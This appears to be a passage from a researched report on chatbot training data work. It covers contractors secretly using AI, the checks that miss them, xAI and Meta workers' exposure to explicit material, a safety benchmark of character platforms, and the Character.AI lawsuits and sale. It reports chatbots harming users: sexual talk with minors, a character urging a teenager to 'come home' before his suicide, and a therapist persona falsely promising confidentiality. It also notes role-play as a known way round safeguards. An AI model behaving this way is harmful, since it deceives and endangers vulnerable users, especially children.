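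One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost". Mercor, where two of Cox's sources worked, told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not explain how it confirms this.

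### How pay and deadlines encourage shortcuts

When a company pays per task, workers earn more per hour by finishing each task faster. In the first study by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers earned $1 per summary, or $15 an hour at the estimated four minutes each. A worker who pasted the abstract into a chatbot and finished in one minute would earn at a rate of $60 an hour.

Workers also have little reason to fear losing their pay. On Prolific, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, about the same rate as for other submissions. They approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and whose instructions were known to prohibit AI.

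According to documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and reported by Futurism, Scale AI contractors flooded a project for Google with gibberish, false information and text from GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid.

Tight deadlines can produce careless work even from people who want to do well, and many workers in the union's survey found theirs too short. Instructions can have the same effect. Google's contractors had to judge whether its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, recommended the right dose of a blood pressure drug. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes their guidelines: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." According to Fortune (2023), Google replied that these ratings were not its only way of improving the chatbot.

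Payment per task can't fully explain why workers use AI, because contractors on hourly pay use it too. Using AI may not save time either. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes over the survey questions, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Some people may use a chatbot to avoid thinking about a dull task, and paying by the hour won't prevent that. None of these studies gave the same task to workers on different pay schemes, so it's uncertain how much the pay scheme affects AI use.

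### What the checks miss

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers with experience of crowdsourcing said they had noticed AI-written answers. Most had expected them, but several who took no precautions did not know what to do. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey questionnaire admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

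Many projects begin with a screening test. It can exclude people who lack the skill or misunderstand the guidelines, but it can't show how carefully they will work later. The person who passed may also not be the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people trading and renting out verified accounts on platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier. Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors accounts for fraud.

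Vendors can also hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones, such as a pair in which one reply completely ignores Bea's description. Anyone who fails several is probably not reading. Chatbots can answer such items easily, but workers who use chatbots don't always consult them. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question that leading chatbots all answered correctly, compared with 91% of the other respondents. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. Matters of taste have no known answer, so these items can't test whether a rater took care over a close choice.

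A minimum time limit catches people who click through without reading, and 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use treated unusual speed as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI weren't faster, so a minimum time would have missed most of them. A maximum time keeps costs down but encourages the haste that the other checks are meant to catch.

An audit can catch a bad reply only if the auditor reads it. If a worker secretly uses AI for ten replies and an auditor reads a random 5% of all replies, the auditor has only a 40% chance of reading any of the ten, and would still have to recognise that AI wrote it.

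Companies can also discourage AI use in advance. In the second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image they couldn't copy. But the direct request seemed to lower the quality of the summaries people wrote themselves. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data.

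Using several raters per item works well against random choices, which partly cancel out. But it does little about raters who copy the same chatbot, because they agree with each other and can look more reliable than honest people with different tastes. Meta's finding that one judgement per pair was enough for training was based on the assumption that raters were sincere.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect raters who copy a chatbot's answers. The company has a chatbot answer the same items, then checks whether raters agree with each other in ways the chatbot's answers don't predict. For example, the chatbot might prefer reply A in both of two pairs, while an honest rater and a colleague both choose A in the first pair and B in the second. A rater gains a point each time the two agree on the same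 pair, and loses a point each time the rater's choice in one pair matches the colleague's choice in the other. The honest rater scores two. A rater who copied the chatbot would choose A twice, gaining one point and losing one, for a score of zero.

Researchers used 10,461 real preference comparisons to test a method for scoring raters. They replaced some of the raters with simulated ones that copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. In pairs of one real and one simulated rater, the real rater scored higher about 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple count of agreements. The method works best when the company guesses which chatbot the workers use. Some honest raters still scored below the average cheat.

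Because a few workers account for most AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each worker's warning signs across many tasks. Excluding the 5% of workers with the most AI-assisted submissions would have cut the overall rate of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. The researchers identified those workers from private ChatGPT histories, which a data vendor doesn't have.

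## Private chats, sexual content and legal duties

Data vendors' workers often read what other people type into chatbots. This material is especially sensitive for character models. Users tell companions about their marriages, illnesses and sexual wishes, often because the character asked, and developers need examples of such conversations for the character to handle them well.

Many users supply these examples without realising it. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* summarises a study of six leading developers, all of which train on users' chats by default. Removing names protects users only partly. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which state attorneys general made this argument about Character.AI's chats.

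By March 2025, Character.AI had more than 21.6 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to users who had given an age under 18. The true number of minors is probably higher, since a child can enter an earlier year of birth. A developer that later wants to remove children's chats from its training data will miss the chats of children who did this.

Workers also have to read or write whatever the model should learn to handle, including what it should refuse. Somebody has to invent a sexual request from a child, or read a real one, to teach a character to turn such requests down. Repeated exposure to this material can do lasting harm, as it did to Michael Geoffrey Asia in Nairobi.

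### Faces and voices for xAI's avatars

In April 2025, xAI asked its tutors, the employees who train Grok, to record their faces and voices for a programme called Project Skippy. Business Insider reported on it that July, and the Wall Street Journal added details later in the year.

According to Business Insider, more than 200 employees took part. They recorded 15- to 30-minute conversations in pairs, with one person playing the assistant and the other a user. The project's leader told them that the recordings would teach Grok what a face is and that their faces would never appear in the finished product. Some employees refused to take part.

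The consent form went further than that assurance. According to the Journal's report, as summarised in Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data to Train Anime*, the form gave xAI "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to use the employees' likenesses. The licence never expires, xAI can let other companies use the likenesses, and the employees earn nothing from later uses.

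A company lawyer explained the plan at a staff meeting but did not say clearly whether people could opt out. A week later, tutors received a note saying that providing such data was "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". Employees who signed after reading this could hardly be called volunteers, even if xAI never punished anyone for refusing.

About three months after the meeting, xAI launched Ani, an animated companion who flirts, undresses on request and makes explicit sexual comments. The Journal reported that xAI wanted the recordings for avatars, including companions like Ani, and that some employees who had supplied recordings disliked how sexualised Ani was. xAI replied only with "Legacy Media Lies".

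These reports are good evidence that xAI collected the recordings and planned to use them for avatars. They do not connect any particular recording to Ani, or show that her face or voice copies an employee's. Such recordings mainly teach a model how faces move and how people sound when they talk, so Ani's sexual remarks more likely come from her character description and from training on other conversations. This may be little comfort to the employees, because a smile recorded during a chat with a colleague could still help animate a character they find offensive.

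### Explicit material in tutors' work

In September 2025, Business Insider published a second investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Some had to review hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files.

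Much of the audio came from Project Rabbit. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* reports that the project began as an attempt to improve Grok's spoken conversation but soon turned to sexual content. Workers transcribed users' conversations with Grok. One worker compared the job to "eavesdropping" because the users did not know anybody might be listening. A parallel branch, called Fluffy, was supposed to teach Grok to talk to children.

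Grok occasionally produced illegal material involving minors. xAI told workers to flag this output and keep it separate so that it would not affect later training, but workers had to see the material to flag it. Some left because of the psychological strain, and xAI later looked for recruits who had experience with adult content or were comfortable labelling it.

In spring 2025, xAI asked staff on its human data team to sign a waiver accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The Independent's summary of the investigation adds that the waiver warned of possible trauma and psychological stress. It also repeats insiders' allegation that xAI trained Grok for lewd conversation and relaxed its safeguards to make the chatbot more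 popular.

Allowing sexual content also makes the raters' job harder. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a firm limit faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas" (*Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Stanford Center for Internet and Society). For each conversation, a rater for Ani has to decide whether the user might be 15 and whether the character in the scene is supposed to be an adult, while a rater for an ordinary assistant can mark down every sexual reply.

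We can't estimate how many tutors see such material from twelve people out of about 30, because people who have had bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The interviews also do not show how the work changed Grok. Common Sense Media (2026) found in tests that Grok used sexually violent language even in its Kids Mode. This suggests that the separation between adult and children's content had failed, but the fault could lie in the filters, the prompts or the training.

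### Meta's contractors and its rules on minors

In August 2025, Business Insider spoke to four contractors who had reviewed conversations with Meta's AI through the vendors Outlier and Alignerr. The contractors said they had seen names, phone numbers, selfies and explicit photos, and that people treated the chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Some thought unredacted personal details were more common in this work than in similar projects for other companies.

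Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle any personal information they encounter. The contractors' accounts suggest that these limits did not always work. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily also have instructions for handling personal details that the company's filter misses, so both companies expect contractors to see some personal information.

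A few days later, Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training them. The document permitted chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe sexual acts to a child during role-play. It said that its examples were not necessarily ideal replies. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

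Standards like these can affect a persona even if nobody intends to make it romantic. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a character that she loves him, and workers compare an affectionate reply with one that gently changes the subject. If the standards allow both replies, workers can choose whichever they find more engaging. The reward model will then learn from their taste, and nothing in the ratings will teach it to prefer the second reply because of the child's age.

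Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesperson called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, the company said it would train its chatbots not to hold romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In September, Business Insider reported on revised guidelines for contractors, which prohibited romantic role-play with minors and role-play in which the chatbot pretends to be a minor. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

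The revised guidelines give raters a clear rule, but raters can apply it only if they know that the user is a minor. A rater who sees one anonymous conversation can only infer this from remarks about school or parents. Removing personal details to protect users' privacy can make that inference harder.

### How often characters give unsafe answers

Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 popular services, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Talkie, to compare their safety. They presented the study, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

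The researchers took 5,000 difficult questions from an existing safety test with 16 categories, such as fraud, adult content and illegal activities. On each platform, they divided the questions among the 100 most popular characters, 50 to each, and then repeated the test with 100 other characters chosen at random. They asked each question twice in a new chat, because some characters open with a fixed reply, and joined the two answers. A model then rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as unsafe.

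On average, the 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%. LoveScape had the lowest, at just under 39%, which was still higher than that of any of the general-purpose models. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate among the platforms.

Some characters are allowed to produce adult content, so the researchers did not count their sexual answers as unsafe. Characters without that permission still failed 46% of the questions in the adult category. On topics where the general models hardly ever failed, such as prejudice and common misconceptions, the typical platform failed about 60% of the time.

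These rates come from questions chosen to provoke bad answers, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations become harmful. An adult user may also want a fictional villain to make a threatening speech. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a world of inoffensive characters would be dull, and they worry more about villains who give usable advice on committing fraud.

The study suggests that character descriptions, most of which come from users, influence how often characters give unsafe answers. Rates of unsafe answers differed between characters on the same platform by more than chance would explain. Cruel characters' rates were about 13 percentage points above their platform's average, and those of villains and members of criminal groups were more than 15 points above it. Humble characters' rates were about 10 points below. The researchers could identify the less safe characters fairly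 well from such traits, after leaving out those with middling scores.

Descriptions of this kind don't seem to explain the whole difference between platforms and general models. If humble characters are 10 points below an average of about 65%, they still give unsafe answers to roughly 55% of questions, three times the rate of the general models. But the general models weren't playing characters. Role-play is a well-known way of getting round safeguards, so perhaps giving a model any character to play, even a humble one, makes unsafe answers more likely.

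The platforms' training could also be responsible. Many of them fine-tune models to stay in character and to allow sexual content, which could change how the models behave on other subjects too, as in emergent misalignment. Consistent with this, characters allowed adult content gave unsafe responses more often on all nine platforms where the researchers could compare, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so they offer training as one possible cause, alongside prompts and missing filters.

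To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same character descriptions to a platform's model and to the model it was based on, then test both again with no description. If the platform's model did worse even without a description, training would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need to examine the training data to find out whether paid workers, users or other models had written the harmful examples.

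Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 platforms, and the difference was significant on eight. Users may prefer less restrained characters, or a few types of character may happen to be both popular and unsafe. Either way, a model trained mainly on a company's most active conversations will learn disproportionately from characters like these. Meta limits any one character to 3% of the conversations, which prevents a single favourite from dominating but doesn't prevent a popular type of character from doing so.

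### Which laws reach the training data

Most of the new rules on companion chatbots regulate what a chatbot does when people use it, rather than the conversations used to train it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue. A developer may need to change its training to comply, but the law doesn't cover whose conversations the developer may train on.

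A separate Californian law requires developers to disclose information about their training data but doesn't limit what they can use. QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data*, a page published under section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, covers what kinds of data the company uses, how it acquired them and whether they include personal information. Users can learn from general disclosures like this that a company trains on chats, but not whether it trained on theirs.

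China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since July 2026, come closer to regulating both. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published a draft that would have required companies to get a user's separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from conversations. The draft also set standards for cleaning and labelling training data and for checking the safety of synthetic data. For the product, it proposed reminders after two hours of continuous use, a special mode for minors, and human intervention when a user threatened suicide.

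In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company uses personal data, including for training. A company needs a legal basis for using someone's chats, and people have rights over data about them. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for failings that included having no valid legal basis and no proper age checks. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained its model.

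The GDPR can also cover text from paid workers. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists material from crowd workers among the sources that may contain personal data. If an identifiable worker mentions her divorce while playing a character, paying her doesn't necessarily settle every question about how the company may use that detail.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can show the types of data a company used without identifying individual conversations. Under the same law, chatbots must make clear that they are AI unless it is obvious.

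The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they develop and approve characters, test for harm to children, make money from engagement, and use personal information from conversations. The companies must answer, but the orders set no rules for how they train their models.

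| Rule or inquiry | Training data | Finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | No direct limits | AI notices, suicide procedures, protections for minors |
| California's section 3111 | Disclosure of sources and personal information | Not covered |
| China's rules on human-like interaction, as drafted | Consent for sensitive chats, standards for data | Time reminders, a mode for minors, crisis intervention |
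| GDPR | Legal basis and individual rights | Applies to personal data used in chats |
| EU AI Act | Public summary for general-purpose models | AI notices |
| FTC inquiry | Questions about personal information | Questions about characters and harm to minors |

None of these measures directly limits how much disturbing material a contractor has to read. That depends on employment law, the contract and the vendor.

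### The Character.AI cases and sale

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had formed a close relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. According to her complaint, the relationship was emotionally and sexually abusive, and the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it moments before his death. Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds.

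In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not immediately available. The previous autumn, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, so there will be no trial about how the company trained the character her son talked to.

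Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI that January. The suit alleges that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, then used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed that it did so (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Kentucky still has to prove these claims, though the company itself says that it trains on users' interactions.

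Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its app, models and users' chats up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). In an objection filed in November, they asked the court to exclude sensitive categories of data, and the models trained on them, from the sale.

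Character.AI's characters had told some users that their secrets were safe. One posing as a therapist promised testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose information during a sale of the business, but another notice said it did not sell personal information for money. The bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman because of this ambiguity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

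No one has traced the promise of confidentiality to a training example. The model may have picked it up along with the role of therapist, as other chatbots pick up claims about having a human life. Workers who write or rate such a character need to know what the company does with chats, because otherwise they might reward the promise for sounding warm and convincing.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the bid is worth $32 million in total, and that Disney will pay a further $20 million for a technology licence. Adult users' chats will move to the new owner so that they can continue their conversations. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the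 accounts and associated data of users under 18 will not be transferred.

This exclusion partly meets the states' objection, but the transferred accounts could still include those of minors whom the company classified as adults. The states think there are many such accounts, because Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. The exclusion also doesn't undo any training on children's chats, and the sale includes the models. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training text even after the original chats are deleted, and that people can sometimes recover it.

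The FTC has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, it required the company formerly known as Weight Watchers to destroy models built with personal information that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. It had earlier imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo app that had used people's faces. European data protection authorities have also said that deleting a model is a possible remedy for unlawful training.

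For Character.AI, such an order would require working out which models were trained on which chats. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied. If those records are accurate, a court could target particular models. But deletion could destroy much of what the buyer is paying for if children's chats were used to train all of them.

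The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026. If the judge approves the sale, the company expects to complete the transfer around the end of the month.
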